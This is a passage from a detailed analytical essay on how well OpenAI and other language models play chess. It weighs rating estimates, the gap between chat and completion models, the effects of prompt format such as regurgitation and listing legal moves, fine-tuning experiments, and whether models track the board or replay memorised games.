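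The range around 1,643 is probably too narrow, because some of the games were nearly the same. On 22 April 2026 the model played White three times against the engine maia-1900, and chessbenchllm shows that each game was drawn after 45 moves, when the same position had come up five times. Repeating a game adds to the total without adding much information. Acher had worried about this problem, but Stockfish varied its play enough to prevent it in his games.

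The prompt may also have lowered the result. The standard prompt that chessbenchllm describes includes a FEN, a text drawing of the board, the list of moves and an instruction to answer in the form "e2e4". If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct received the same prompt, it was not just continuing a game record.

Converting from Lichess to FIDE lowers the estimate further. The leaderboard's rough conversion, based on survey data from players, turns a Lichess rating of 1,740 into a FIDE rating of about 1,470. The survey does not go as low as 1,643, but the FIDE equivalent would presumably be below 1,450. The leaderboard's creator also expects language models to do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding a weakness and exploiting it repeatedly. The LessWrong reader who kept the position closed against ParrotChess was doing something similar.

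The model's strength against weakened engines is fairly well established. With a PGN prompt and a temperature of 0, its rating was about 1,750; 1,800 is possible but a little high. Its strength against people is much less certain, and a FIDE rating anywhere from about 1,400 to 1,800 would fit the evidence. Any rating in that range would make it a respectable club player. Narrowing the range would have taken a long series of games against people with FIDE ratings.

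### Repeating the tests

It is probably too late to run a new test, because the model's shutdown date has passed. OpenAI announced the shutdown a year ahead, on 26 September 2025, and recommended two newer models as replacements. The games on chessbenchllm show that the model was still available in April 2026. OpenAI says that developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, so a new test may still be possible, but not for an ordinary user.

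OpenAI has probably also shut down the chat models that Acher used for comparison. It scheduled gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and neither was on its November list of upcoming shutdowns.

The rating estimate can be made more accurate without any new games by the model. Stockfish 16 is free, so anyone can play the skill levels Acher used against opponents with well-established ratings, work out how strong those levels were, and recalculate the model's rating from its score of 142 points out of 439.

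## Why did the chat models play so much worse?

Acher also collected 305 games by three other OpenAI models. Two were chat models: gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The third, text-davinci-003, was an older completion model. *Debunking the Chessboard* gives these results against Stockfish:

| Model | Type | Games | Games with an illegal output | Rating, legal games only | Rating, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
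| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1,743 | 1,696 |
| gpt-4 | chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1,371 | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | none | none |
| text-davinci-003 | completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | none | none |

GPT-4 could often finish a game. Its games averaged 48 moves, almost as many as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's, and the longest ran to 128. But it scored only 4.5 points out of 94. With a score that low, chance could shift its rating by 150 points or more, but the gap between the two models was much larger, at about 390 points. GPT-4 played weakly even when it kept to the rules, with a rating of only 1,371 in the games without illegal moves.

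The shares of spoiled games, 32% and 16%, make the two models look closer than they were. Most of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's illegal outputs were the marker 1-0, usually in lost positions. GPT-4's were nearly all moves that the position did not allow, except for "Checkmate!" and perhaps "Kg1.", which Acher's program may have misread because of the full stop. Without those two, GPT-4 made about one truly illegal move in 160, compared with one in 3,800 for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Twelve of GPT-4's 30 bad outputs were king moves. A king may not move onto a square that an enemy piece attacks, so a player has to know where the enemy pieces are to avoid illegal king moves.

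gpt-3.5-turbo did much worse. It produced an illegal move in 28 of its 30 games against Stockfish and lost the other two. Acher also matched it against a program that picks its moves at random, and it got through only 6 of 23 games, though it won all six.

GPT-4 failed in 26 of its 85 games against the random program, partly because of notation. Eight of the 26 bad outputs were a move number with no move after it, and three were pawn captures on the last row that left out the piece the pawn became.

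Chat tuning may not fully explain the poor play, because text-davinci-003, a completion model given a PGN prompt, also played very badly. It produced an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, including all 21 against the random program. It wrote these moves in correct notation, but the pieces could not make them. Its games lasted 12 moves on average, and it lost its one legal game in 16 moves. Changing the PGN header did not help. Instruction tuning does not explain the difference between the two completion models, because both had it.

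### Dynomight's 13 models

In November 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight tested a wider range of models in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*. The 13 models were a mix of OpenAI models and open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each played Stockfish at its lowest setting. The prompt told the model that it was a chess grandmaster and asked for its next move in standard notation. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played well, and every other model played badly.

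To prevent illegal moves by the open models, Dynomight listed the legal moves and used a grammar, a filter that allows only tokens that spell one of those moves. OpenAI's interface did not fully support grammars, so the closed models got up to ten attempts to produce a legal move. If all of them failed, the program played a random legal move.

A commenter on Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) objected that this is not a fair measure of playing strength. That would be a good objection to a rating, but it makes the failures in this test more striking. Acher's models lost a game as soon as they broke the rules, while Dynomight's could lose only by playing badly, and nearly all of them did. (The random moves would have hurt any closed model that needed them often.)

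The same commenter wondered whether Stockfish had generated the list of legal moves with the best moves first, which would favour a model that tended to pick moves near the top. But only the open models were restricted to a list, so the order could not have helped gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The prompt is a bigger problem, because some of the models were base models and Dynomight gave them an instruction. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that testers don't usually evaluate base models this way, and suggested repeating the test with a text to complete. The base models may therefore have been better than they looked.

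After the reports of 2023, Rauno had assumed that base models were generally decent at chess. It was also surprising that, outside OpenAI, the base and chat versions of a model scored much more alike. But if a base model can barely play, it has little chess ability for chat tuning to damage, so one would expect a small gap whether or not chat tuning does much harm.

Hackaday's explanation was that instruct models do better with instructions because OpenAI tuned them for that. But this does not explain why text-davinci-003 failed, or why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did so well in 2023 with prompts that contained no instructions.

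Dynomight suggested four explanations. Large base models might be able to play chess until instruction tuning destroys the ability. OpenAI might have trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games. Certain models might have a special architecture, meaning the way their layers and connections are arranged. Or different kinds of training data might compete for room in a model, so that it learns chess well only if chess makes up enough of the data. Many readers settled on a fifth explanation, that OpenAI was cheating. Dynomight then said in an update to the post that the real cause was now clear and that nobody had guessed it.

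### Was there a chess engine behind the interface?

In the comments on Dynomight's post, one reader offered to bet money that the model was passing its games to a chess engine through function calling, which lets a language model use outside software. The idea was also popular on the forum Hacker News, in a thread about the post. A user called swiftcoder suggested that OpenAI had seen chess as a benchmark worth winning and had built a special case for it into gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. On this theory, OpenAI left the special case out of later models because chess was no longer bringing it press coverage.

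Another user replied with a link to the code change that had added chess tests to OpenAI's evaluations. That is evidence that someone wanted to measure chess ability, but not direct evidence of an engine. A company that wanted better chess scores could also train its model on more chess games.

The games gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played do not look like an engine's. In Acher's games it moved pinned pieces, jumped over pieces that were in the way and answered with the start of a comment about Peter Leko, none of which engines do. It also played the Bongcloud in reply to Carlini's. It was still reasonable to suspect that an engine was involved, since OpenAI had published very little about the model and outsiders could see only its input and output text.

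The effect of temperature is even harder to explain if the model was using an engine. Raising it from 0 to 0.8 lowered the model's rating by 223 points, but that setting should make almost no difference to a move that an engine has already chosen. OpenAI would also have had to weaken the engine on purpose, because an ordinary one would have beaten all of Acher's opponents easily. A company trying to win a benchmark seems very unlikely to build a system that plays at a rating of 1,750 and sometimes resigns by accident.

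A Hacker News user, derefr, later proposed a version of the theory that avoids most of these problems. In this version, the model might detect chess notation and pass the game to a second language model trained mostly on chess. Or it might switch on a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for one task. In both cases a language model would still choose the moves, so the moves would still depend on the prompt and the temperature.

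The games don't rule out this explanation, but there is no evidence for it, and what OpenAI has disclosed about its training data makes it unnecessary.

### How much chess did OpenAI train on?

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), an OpenAI paper on whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's answers, disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4 had learned from PGN games by players rated 1,800 or higher. Carlini had guessed that models learn good moves because most games online are good. For GPT-4, at least, OpenAI had made sure the games were good by filtering out weaker players.

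The researchers also tested base models of various sizes from the GPT-4 family, without chat tuning, on chess puzzles from Lichess. They wrote each puzzle as the list of moves that led to the position, to match the format used in pretraining, and asked for the first move of the solution. In one easy example, White's last move puts a rook on c1, and the answer is Qxc1+, which captures the rook with check.

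The models were good at solving puzzles even without training on them, and the larger ones did better. Some models did worse after training on a much weaker model's answers than with no extra training. Training on easy puzzles with correct answers improved average scores, but not scores on puzzles rated 2,000 or more.

So GPT-4's poor results against Stockfish do not mean it had never learned chess. Models from the same family could find good moves when given only a plain list of moves to continue. However, a game requires dozens of good moves in a row rather than the one needed for a puzzle, and the paper does not give the base models' playing strength. Power's unsupported figure of 1,800 is still the only public estimate from OpenAI.

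OpenAI has not made a similar disclosure for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but there is some indirect evidence. In *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt sampled text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, the base models that OpenAI had announced alongside gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. He prompted each model with only the marker that separates documents, at a temperature of 1. A model trained to predict text should then produce each kind of document about as often as it appeared in the training data. About 4% of davinci-002's outputs and 1% of babbage-002's were chess games.

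These are percentages of documents. Chess records are short, so their share of the tokens must be lower, and Greenblatt guesses 1% or perhaps less. He also mentions that OpenAI might have used less chess in pretraining and then fine-tuned the models on a mix that contained more.

If chess made up even 1% of a trillion-token training set, that would be 10 billion tokens. A 40-move game takes about 320 tokens, at eight tokens for each numbered pair of moves, so the training set would hold about 30 million games, far more than the 2.8 million on which Noever and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2.

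Training data is the most natural explanation for text-davinci-003's poor play. The model was older, and OpenAI may have trained it on much less chess. The other companies whose models Dynomight tested may also have trained them on much less chess. Acher had left open models such as Llama 2 out of his experiments because he doubted that their developers had trained them on chess games.

The idea that different kinds of data compete is hard to separate from this one, because both predict that a model with a larger share of chess in its data will play better. To tell them apart, someone would have to train two models on the same games but add a lot of other text to one.

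Training data does not explain the chat models' poor play nearly as well. GPT-4 had plenty of good games in its pretraining and still rated only about 1,300 in Acher's test. The names gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct suggest two versions of one model. If so, they started from the same pretraining data, yet gpt-3.5-turbo could hardly finish a game. But Acher stresses that outsiders do not know what OpenAI trained these models on or how they are related, so gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have had extra chess data.

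Architecture is an even weaker explanation. The two GPT-3.5 models probably also share an architecture, so it would not explain the difference between them. Ordinary transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can learn chess. Ruoss and colleagues trained one that reached a rating of 2,895 against people. Architecture might account for some of the differences between companies' models, but nobody has shown that it does.

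### Did chat tuning destroy the ability or hide it?

Acher thought chat tuning was the main reason for GPT-4's weak play. He also presented his results as the first firm proof that tuning GPT models for conversation harms their performance on a clearly specified task. His experiment does not prove this, because he gave the two kinds of model different prompts.

Acher first tried sending his PGN prompts to the chat models, but they tended to explain things instead of moving, or gave moves his program could not read. He then switched to the chat layout, with one message per move. As a result, like Slatton before him, he compared a completion model given a game record with a chat model given a different kind of input. GPT-4 also tended to answer with a series of moves, so Acher had to write extra code to find the one it was supposed to be playing. In his discussion, he lists the prompt and the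 training data as other possible causes, which is more cautious than his headline conclusion.

One possible explanation is that chat tuning damages a model's chess skill itself. Tuning changes the same weights that pretraining set, and the conversations used for tuning probably contain very little chess, so nothing in the process would protect the skill. Raters reward answers they find helpful and clear, and a model can get better at writing those while getting worse at chess.

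Or the chat models could still have the ability, but the chat format might not bring it out. The good moves in the pretraining data appeared in long, unbroken game records. A chat splits the moves into separate, labelled messages, so it looks more like an online conversation about chess than a tournament archive, and the moves in those conversations are often bad.

If a chat model's chess ability is damaged, no prompt should get good chess out of it, and repairing the ability should take a lot of training. If the ability is only hidden, a better prompt or a little fine-tuning should bring most of it back.

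The evidence mostly favours the view that chat models' chess ability is hidden. The LessWrong tester had already got much better play out of GPT-3.5 just by changing the prompt. Dynomight came to a similar view in a follow-up post a week after the first. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarises the theory as mainly a difference between completion models and chat models, where something about turning the task into a conversation makes the moves much worse. Dynomight also got far better chess out of GPT-4o, a later chat model, with enough work on the prompt.

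Evidence from fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. A reader told Dynomight that an OpenAI employee had been collecting chess data and fine-tuning on it in public, and guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on this data. The linked Twitter post dates from January 2024, four months after the model's release, so it is not good evidence for that guess. Dynomight took the post to mean that about 100 examples are enough to bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. If so, the chat version must already have had most of the necessary ability, because 100 examples are far too few to learn chess from. GPT-2 still made illegal moves 10% of the time after training on millions of games.

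Tuning could still have made the chat models worse at chess. A chat model that recovers to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have been stronger before its tuning, especially if it is a larger model like GPT-4. Also, Kuo and colleagues had found that repeating the full list of moves in every message did not make gpt-3.5-turbo any better at following the rules, so including the game record in the prompt is not always enough.

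Slatton first suspected RLHF, but that explanation now looks too broad. OpenAI describes gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as an InstructGPT-style model, and Hackaday points out that OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning a GPT model heavily on human feedback. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct went through the same process, human feedback alone does not ruin a model's chess. The harm would have to come from something more specific, such as training on conversations or the chat format.

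A LessWrong commenter suggested testing Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an open model that seems to have had instruction tuning but no RLHF. This could help separate the effects of the two kinds of training, but only if the model had learned enough chess in the first place.

### The same model before and after tuning

The best explanation so far is that OpenAI's models could play because they had learned from a large number of decent games, and the chat models played badly in large part because the chat format did not bring out that ability. It is still unknown how much lasting damage the chat tuning did. Testing this would require giving the same game records and chat messages to two copies of a model that plays well, one from before chat tuning and one from after. If the tuned copy played badly only in chat, the format would be the cause, but if it also played badly from game records, the tuning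 would have damaged its ability to play.

OpenAI is best placed to run this test because it has both versions of its models. But its published results for GPT-4's base models are on puzzles, while Acher tested the chat version in whole games. Neither kind of result can be converted into the other.

Researchers outside OpenAI have run smaller comparisons. *ChessGPT* (2023) produced a suitable pair of models. Its researchers made ChessGPT-Base by fine-tuning RedPajama-3B, an open base model with three billion parameters, on a large collection of chess material. They then trained it on questions and answers and on general conversations, some written by other chatbots, to make ChessGPT-Chat.

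This is close to a small version of the missing experiment. But the researchers wanted to build a useful chess assistant, not to measure how conversation affects playing strength. Their model also used the player ratings in its prompt less than they had hoped, so it may have been too weak to show how much playing strength a better model would lose.

*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compared the base and instruct versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B and got the opposite result from Acher's. The instruct version scored better on chess and was better at following the required answer format. It was also consistently ahead after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by strengthening the answers that earn a reward.

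So instruction tuning does not always make a model worse at chess. However, the prompt contained instructions, a FEN and a list of the legal moves. This format suits a model that has learned to follow instructions, but gives a base model no game record to continue. The researchers left a fuller study of the instruct models for later.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has much better control over what its models learned. The researchers pretrained models on 54 billion tokens of Lichess games from 2022, balanced across players rated from 800 to 3,000, so they know exactly how much chess was in the training data. They then studied the models through post-training, the stage in which developers normally turn a base model into an assistant. But their post-training consisted of 156,000 chess puzzles, which would be expected to help a chess model. Repeating the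 experiment with ordinary conversations instead of puzzles would come much closer to answering the question about GPT-4.

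## How much does the format of the prompt change the play?

Slatton and Acher each changed the prompt when they changed the model, so their results don't show the effect of either change alone. Other tests kept the same model and varied only the text around the moves. Some changes that look important had almost no effect, but a single extra space could make a model play much worse.

### Names and ratings in the header

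In *Debunking the Chessboard*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played about as well with a plainer header as with Acher's standard one, which named Magnus Carlsen. Some people had thought the model played well because of the famous name. Acher's plainer header was for a "Chess tournament" in Rennes, with invented player names, "MVL, Magnus" and "Ivanchuk, Ian", and lower ratings of 2,737 and 2,612. In 99 games at temperature 0, the model earned a rating of 1,752 with this header, compared with 1,742 for the original.

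The 1,742 figure matches the one for all games at temperature 0, so it probably includes the 99 games with the new header. Removing them would lower it to about 1,738, which is still very close. With so few games, though, chance could hide a real difference of about 80 points.

Acher also concluded that the header had no effect on legal play. Illegal outputs occurred in 19 of the 99 games with the new header and in 51 of the other 340. But those 340 include every game at temperature 0.8, where illegal outputs were much more common. At temperature 0 alone, the counts are 19 of 99 (19%) with the new header and 22 of about 239 (9%) with the old one. If the header had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred tries.

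Sixteen of the 19 outputs were the marker 1-0, which the model wrote almost only when it was losing with Black. The gap may therefore have arisen because Acher happened to use the new header more often when the model was Black. The model lost few points through these accidental resignations because most of the games were already lost.

Both headers described strong players and a White win, so Acher's test cannot show how a header for two beginners would affect play. Carlini thought the ratings in his own header did not matter much, but did not run a comparison. Acher found that more directive prompts, beginning with words like "You play a chess game", worked less well than a bare game record, even though gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was tuned to follow instructions.

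### Spaces, castling and check signs

Dynomight found that the open models played far worse when the prompt ended in a space. This happens because many tokens include the space before a word. In a game record, "2. Nf3" might become the tokens "2", ".", " N", "f" and "3". If the prompt ends at "2.", the model can continue with " N", as it learned to do in training. If the prompt ends with a space, that space becomes a separate token, and the model has to continue with "N" alone. This sequence is rare in its training data because the space and the letter normally share a token.

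Leaving out the space caused Carlini's castling error, because "O-O" followed by "-O" is also normal in game records. Adding a space prevented the error but created the unusual token, so it made sense for Carlini to add one only after kingside castling. Another solution would be to leave the prompt unchanged and reject any continuation that does not begin with a space.

Small marks also matter for reasons other than tokenization. The blogger Prince describes ChessGPT, an eight-layer model trained on about 16 million PGN games (not one of the 2023 models of the same name). Each of its tokens is a single character, so spaces cannot merge with letters. Yet when researchers removed the "+" from moves that gave check, the model had a nearly 40% chance of predicting an illegal move.

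A human reader who knows the position can see a check without the check sign (+). But every check in the training data was marked with one, so the model could learn to rely on the sign instead of working out whether the king was under attack. A test that left out the signs would make this model look much worse than it was. Larger models might depend on them less.

### Making a chat model repeat the game

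The format made a much bigger difference with chat models. In the follow-up post that Willison summarises, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Two changes to the prompt helped most. The first was to include three examples, each with an input and the move the model should give. The second, which Dynomight called regurgitation, was to have the model write out the whole game before adding its next move.

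Repeating the game before choosing a move might help a chat model because it restores the familiar format of a game record. The model normally starts its answer just after a marker for a new message, where its training has mostly taught it to write prose. If it first writes "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3.", the next move continues an unbroken game record, much as it would for a completion model, although the conversation still appears earlier in the text.

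Another reason, according to Willison, is that repeating the moves helps the model reconstruct the position. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing the game out gives it more computation before it has to choose a move. It can also process the moves again after reading the request for the next one.

The two explanations are compatible, but there is some evidence that extra writing is not enough. Kuo and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and board descriptions made gpt-3.5-turbo play worse, although both gave it more tokens to work with. They also put the full list of moves in every message, which did not reduce illegal attempts, but in their test the model received the list. In Dynomight's prompt, the model wrote the list itself just before its move. A good test to separate the explanations would be to have a chat model write something else of the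 same length before it moves.

A model that regurgitates the game record before every move writes about 6,500 tokens over a 40-move game, at eight tokens for each numbered pair of moves. The moves alone would take a few hundred. The model can also copy the record incorrectly. The player who used a similar prompt with ChatGPT in early 2023 sometimes had to ask again because the history contained a mistake.

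GPT-4o nearly matched gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but GPT-4o is the later model, so the prompt may not have brought out everything it could do. Dynomight also tried fine-tuning, but Willison found the fine-tuning results less convincing than the results from better prompts.

### Listing the legal moves

It seems obvious that a list of the legal moves should help a model that keeps making illegal ones. Dynomight found that it made GPT-4o's play worse. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for language models, has figures for GPT-4.1 that suggest why. They give the share of its answers that were legal and the share that matched a top move, with and without the list:

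| Record of earlier moves | Legal, with list | Top move, with list | Legal, no list | Top move, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 25.0% | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Plain list of moves in UCI | 97.2% | 29.0% | 70.2% | 26.2% |
| PGN | 97.0% | 28.7% | 75.4% | 34.5% |

UCI here means a computer notation that gives the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, such as g1f3 for Nf3.

Listing the legal moves in the prompt nearly eliminated illegal moves, but GPT-4.1 chose the top move most often with a PGN record and no list. The list may hurt because most of its 30 or so moves are bad and because it makes the prompt look less like a game record. Part of the difference could also be a selection effect. If GPT-4.1 answered illegally more often in hard positions, and the top-move rate counts only legal answers, then the rate without a list would cover easier positions on average.

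Without the list, changing the earlier moves from UCI to PGN raised the share of top moves from 26.2% to 34.5%. Both versions describe the same game, so the extra information in a move history cannot explain the gain.

The value of listing the legal moves depends on the penalty for an illegal one. If one illegal move loses the game, raising the share of legal moves from 75% to 97% matters far more than finding slightly fewer top moves. This may be why models in the benchmark *LLM Chess* (2025) scored lower when they could no longer ask for the legal moves. The models blundered less when the prompt included the earlier moves.

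### Chapman's two kinds of prompt

The most careful study of prompt format is Theodore Chapman's *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (2024). It compared many prompts for gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that had failed to finish 28 of Acher's 30 games against Stockfish, and used gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a reference.

Instead of playing full games, Chapman stopped existing games at a random point and asked for the next move. The positions came from three collections:

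- about 6,000 games between people on Lichess, with at least 30 minutes for each player
- about 500 games between different levels of Stockfish 16
- about 300 games played by gpt-3.5-turbo or gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

All the positions came from the third move or later, when models are less likely to give a move in the wrong format. The temperature was 1, higher than in most of the tests of playing strength.

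Chapman's main measure was the share of illegal answers. The second was regret, which is how much worse Stockfish rates the position after the model's move than after the move Stockfish would choose. If White would be ahead by 0.6 pawns after Stockfish's move but behind by 0.4 after the model's, the regret is one pawn.

Regret can be calculated only for legal moves. To compare prompts fairly, Chapman used only the positions where no prompt produced an illegal move, which excluded many of the hardest positions. Regret also varied a lot between positions, so small differences between prompts were hard to detect.

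In one family of prompts, a system message described the task and a single user message held the whole game so far, without a PGN header. The basic system message described the model as a chess tutor that should suggest a move at a rating of 2,000. Removing the rating made very little difference, and so did adding a statement that the model was White, although this was false for half of the positions.

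Adding the sentence "Output your move in algebraic notation without commentary" after the game record greatly improved the results, even though the system message already contained an instruction to omit commentary. Telling the model that it was Black also changed its performance a great deal.

When Chapman added examples of correct output to the prompt, the model did much worse, which is surprising because examples had helped GPT-4o in Dynomight's tests. But Chapman's examples were three isolated moves, one of them written incorrectly ("aRxd3#" instead of "Raxd3#"), while Dynomight's showed an input and the right answer to it.

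In the other family of prompts, each move had its own message, with the opponent's moves labelled as the user's and the model's as its own. Chapman tried this with and without move numbers, with different instructions, and with moves written in words, such as "pawn to e4". These prompts generally led to more illegal moves and worse legal ones, although the change in format was small enough that a person could follow the game by skipping a couple of lines after each move.

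Among the prompts that almost always produced a chess move, legal or not, the rate of illegal moves ranged from about 5% to more than 25%. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which received a PGN record, made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time with White and 0.25% with Black.

Even a low rate of illegal moves adds up over a whole game. A model with a 5% chance of making an illegal move each turn would get through 40 moves without one in only 13% of games (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13). At 0.25%, it would do so in about 90% of games, and at 25%, almost never.

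Among legal moves, though, Chapman couldn't distinguish the chat model's regret with the best prompts from that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. So in positions where both models played legal moves, the chat model may have chosen about equally well.

The comparison between the two models is not entirely fair because only the completion model's prompts had a header. Chapman used Acher's Carlsen header but changed the result so that it always showed a win for the model's side. Acher's results suggest that the names and ratings were unimportant, but he did not test a prompt without a header. The chat prompts can still be compared with each other, since the gap between 5% and 25% came from a single model.

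### What fine-tuning repaired

Chapman then fine-tuned gpt-3.5-turbo separately on several of the prompts using the best-of-N method, in which a model generates several answers and is trained on the best of them.

After fine-tuning, it no longer mattered much whether the prompts with the whole game in one message contained the rating, the examples or the extra sentence. The five models trained on these prompts also tended to choose the same moves, which suggests that they had learned similar behaviour.

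Fine-tuning did not close the gap between the two families. Models trained with one move per message still made clearly more illegal moves than those trained on whole games, even with the same training data. They also matched the fine-tuned whole-game models less often than the chat model did without fine-tuning when given a whole game. Chapman took this as a sign that training on separate messages had failed to activate the same chess-playing behaviour.

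No fine-tuned model played legally as often as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Chapman concluded that either the chat format or the chat tuning was holding the model back under every prompt.

These results make it harder to believe that chat tuning had only hidden the model's ability, because then a little fine-tuning should have restored nearly all of it. They also seem to conflict with Dynomight's reading of an OpenAI employee's post, which was that about 100 examples bring the chat version of GPT-3.5 up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. But "level" could mean either the quality of legal moves, which Chapman's best prompts matched before any fine-tuning, or legality, which Chapman's models never matched.

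Readers objected that Chapman might not have done enough fine-tuning. One asked how many examples the models had seen, how many answers they had generated for each position, and whether Chapman had tried different learning rates or repeated the runs. In this reader's experiments, fine-tuning had very little effect when the learning rate was wrong or the model went through the examples too few times. The reader also suspected that OpenAI's service trained only a small LoRA adapter, which might be too weak.

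The same reader thought that a model might need many more examples of an unfamiliar format, but would have been surprised if it needed a huge amount of data. GPT-3.5 had probably trained on a huge number of games in one notation, so a different layout could make it play worse, much as GPT-4 becomes less capable when it has to write in base64, which encodes data as strings of letters and digits. It was also unclear whether the models would have improved more by training on correct moves instead of the best of their own attempts.

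These objections are strong, and the success within the whole-game family does not refute them. Those prompts were similar to begin with, so a small amount of training could have been enough to close the gap between them but not the larger gap between the families. Chapman would have needed to keep adding examples until the illegal-move rate stopped falling. A gap that remained at that point would have been much better evidence that fine-tuning could not remove it.

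Readers also thought the title claimed too much, since the experiments covered one model and one game. One reader asked Chapman to change it to *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities*. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability that the same model shows more readily with another prompt.

### Training a model to play from a position

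If unfamiliar formats are the problem, training on enough examples should make almost any clear format work. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Complete Chess Games Enable LLM Become A Chess Master*, tried this with FEN, which describes the current position without the moves that led to it. To make ChessLLM, they trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on positions paired with the best move Stockfish found for each. Branwen had suggested a similar change for GPT-2 five years earlier.

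Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of move depends on the current position, and that PGN is inefficient because the record grows with every move while a FEN stays about the same length. ChessLLM learned the FEN format quickly. After 0.5 billion tokens of training, 99.1% of its moves were legal in new positions of the same kind as its training data. In games against Stockfish, a little over 90% were legal when the model had one attempt per move.

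Zhang and colleagues allowed ChessLLM up to ten attempts per move in the rating games and reported an Elo of 1,788, which is hard to accept. The figure is based on 100 games against Stockfish's skill level 2, which they rated at 1,570 to 1,720. ChessLLM won 30, drew one and lost 69, so it should be rated below its opponent. The standard formula gives about 1,500, and the results against levels 0 and 1 give about 1,510 and 1,570. Zhang and colleagues used a formula that updates the rating after each game, so their figure may depend heavily on the rating they started from.

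Even at 1,500, ChessLLM shows that a language model can learn to play from FEN, but FEN may still be a poor prompt for a model that has mostly seen game records. In a LessWrong discussion, *Could illegal moves be explicitly prohibited in the prompt*, one commenter compared playing from a list of moves to playing blindfolded, and another suggested finding a way to give the model the position directly. One of Dynomight's readers remembered models doing much better with a description of the board than with a list of moves. In *ChessArena*, by contrast, adding a PGN record increased GPT-4.1's share of legal moves and its share of top moves, at least when the prompt didn't list the legal moves.

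### How much of the chat gap is format?

Switching from Chapman's worst prompt to the best cut the illegal-move rate of the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, from about 25% to 5%. The completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had a rate of around 0.2%, so the better prompt removed about four-fifths of the gap in percentage points. But the chat model still made illegal moves at least 20 times as often as the completion model, and would have failed to finish most games because of them.

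Format may account for nearly all of the gap in the quality of legal moves, although Chapman's measure left out many of the hardest positions. The remaining illegal moves could come from lasting damage by chat tuning, a difference in training data, or a format that was still not good enough. Even Chapman's best prompts asked for the move at the start of a new message, so the chat model could not continue a record it had just written.

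Having the model repeat the game before each move could matter a lot, since it was one of the two changes that helped GPT-4o most. There is no comparable test for GPT-4. Acher measured GPT-4's rating of about 1,300 with one move per message, the kind of layout that did worse in Chapman's study. The 390-point gap between GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct therefore probably overstates the harm done by chat tuning. Measuring by how much would have required replaying Acher's games with GPT-4 writing out the full record before each move.

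## Does the model follow the position or repeat familiar games?

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct might have continued game records by tracking where the pieces stood in some internal representation of the board. Or it might have matched stretches of play to games in its training data and repeated the moves that usually followed.

The model can't have played whole games from memory, because chess games soon become unique. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, checked 100 games played by his own small chess model and found that by the tenth turn, none matched a game in its training data. Acher's games with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct lasted 50 moves on average.

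But a model could also memorize fragments of games, such as common sequences of moves and the squares where pieces usually stand. GPT-2 may have lost its queen to Alexander this way, by playing a move that often gives check in ordinary games.

A model that relied on fragments of familiar games should play well in normal openings but make many illegal moves once the pieces were in odd places, while a model that followed the position should make legal moves in both cases. Playing strength is a less reliable sign. The model's task is to predict the next move, and people who get into strange positions are often weak players, so even a model that follows the position perfectly might play badly there.

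### Random openings and random opponents

In September 2023 Marcus posted on Twitter about an experiment in which GPT models seemed to play very badly if a game began with random moves, as one would expect if they relied on fragments of familiar games. The post was later deleted. Acher and Paul Calcraft discussed the experiment, ran more games, and concluded that the result was neither conclusive nor reproducible.

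Acher then collected 73 games in which gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct took over against Stockfish after ten random moves. Two of them (2.7%) contained an illegal move, compared with a truly illegal move in 1.4% of his ordinary games. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The true share after random openings was probably below 10%, so the model still played most of these games without an illegal move.

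These games cannot show whether the model played worse, because the random moves usually gave one side a clear advantage. Acher thought calculating a rating from such positions made no sense.

He also played the model against the program that moves at random. The model won 44 of the 45 completed games and drew the other by repetition. Another 16 games ended with an illegal output, but in 13 of these the model left the new piece out of a promotion, and in the other three it started to write a comment. In the completed games, the model made about 650 moves without trying an impossible one, so its rate of impossible moves against this opponent was probably below 0.5%.

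A random opponent is a fairly easy test, however. The games averaged only 14 moves, and the model could follow normal plans with its own pieces while the opponent gave its pieces away.

### Carlini's puzzles and their altered histories

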